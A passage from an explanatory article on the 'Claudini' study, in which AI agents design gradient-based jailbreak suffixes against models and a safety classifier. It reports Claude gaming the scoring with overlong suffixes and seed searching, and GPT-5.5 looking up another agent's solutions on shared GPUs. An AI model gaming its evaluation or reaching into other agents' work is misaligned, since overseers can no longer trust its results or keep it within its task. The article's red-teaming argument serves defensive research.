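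It also leaves out supervision. In one run against OpenAI's safety classifier, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit the scoring by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random seeds and starting new runs from the best suffix of earlier ones. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks did no better on new requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, looked up its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Anyone who repeats such an experiment needs test requests the agent cannot see and someone to read its code.

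The researchers argue that every new defense should have to survive attacks designed by agents, and that claims of robustness are not credible otherwise. By a long-standing rule, a fair test adapts the attack to the defense. Experts rarely have time to do this for every paper, but an agent can do it for a few hundred dollars. Against the safety classifier, the best agent-designed attack succeeded on 80 percent of harmful requests, compared with 47.5 percent for the best published one, so testing with only published attacks would have made the classifier look much stronger than it was.

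They also ask people who propose attacks to tune their baselines this way, or at least to compare against them under equal tuning. This would apply to PGD as much as to GCG, since the 2024 comparison tuned only one of the two.

Such a test would still be a minimum. The agents in *Claudini* improved gradient attacks, which require the model's weights, so outside researchers could not run the same test on a closed model. The *Claudini* researchers also expect better-designed experiments to produce stronger attacks, so a defense that passes today would have to be retested when the agents improve.
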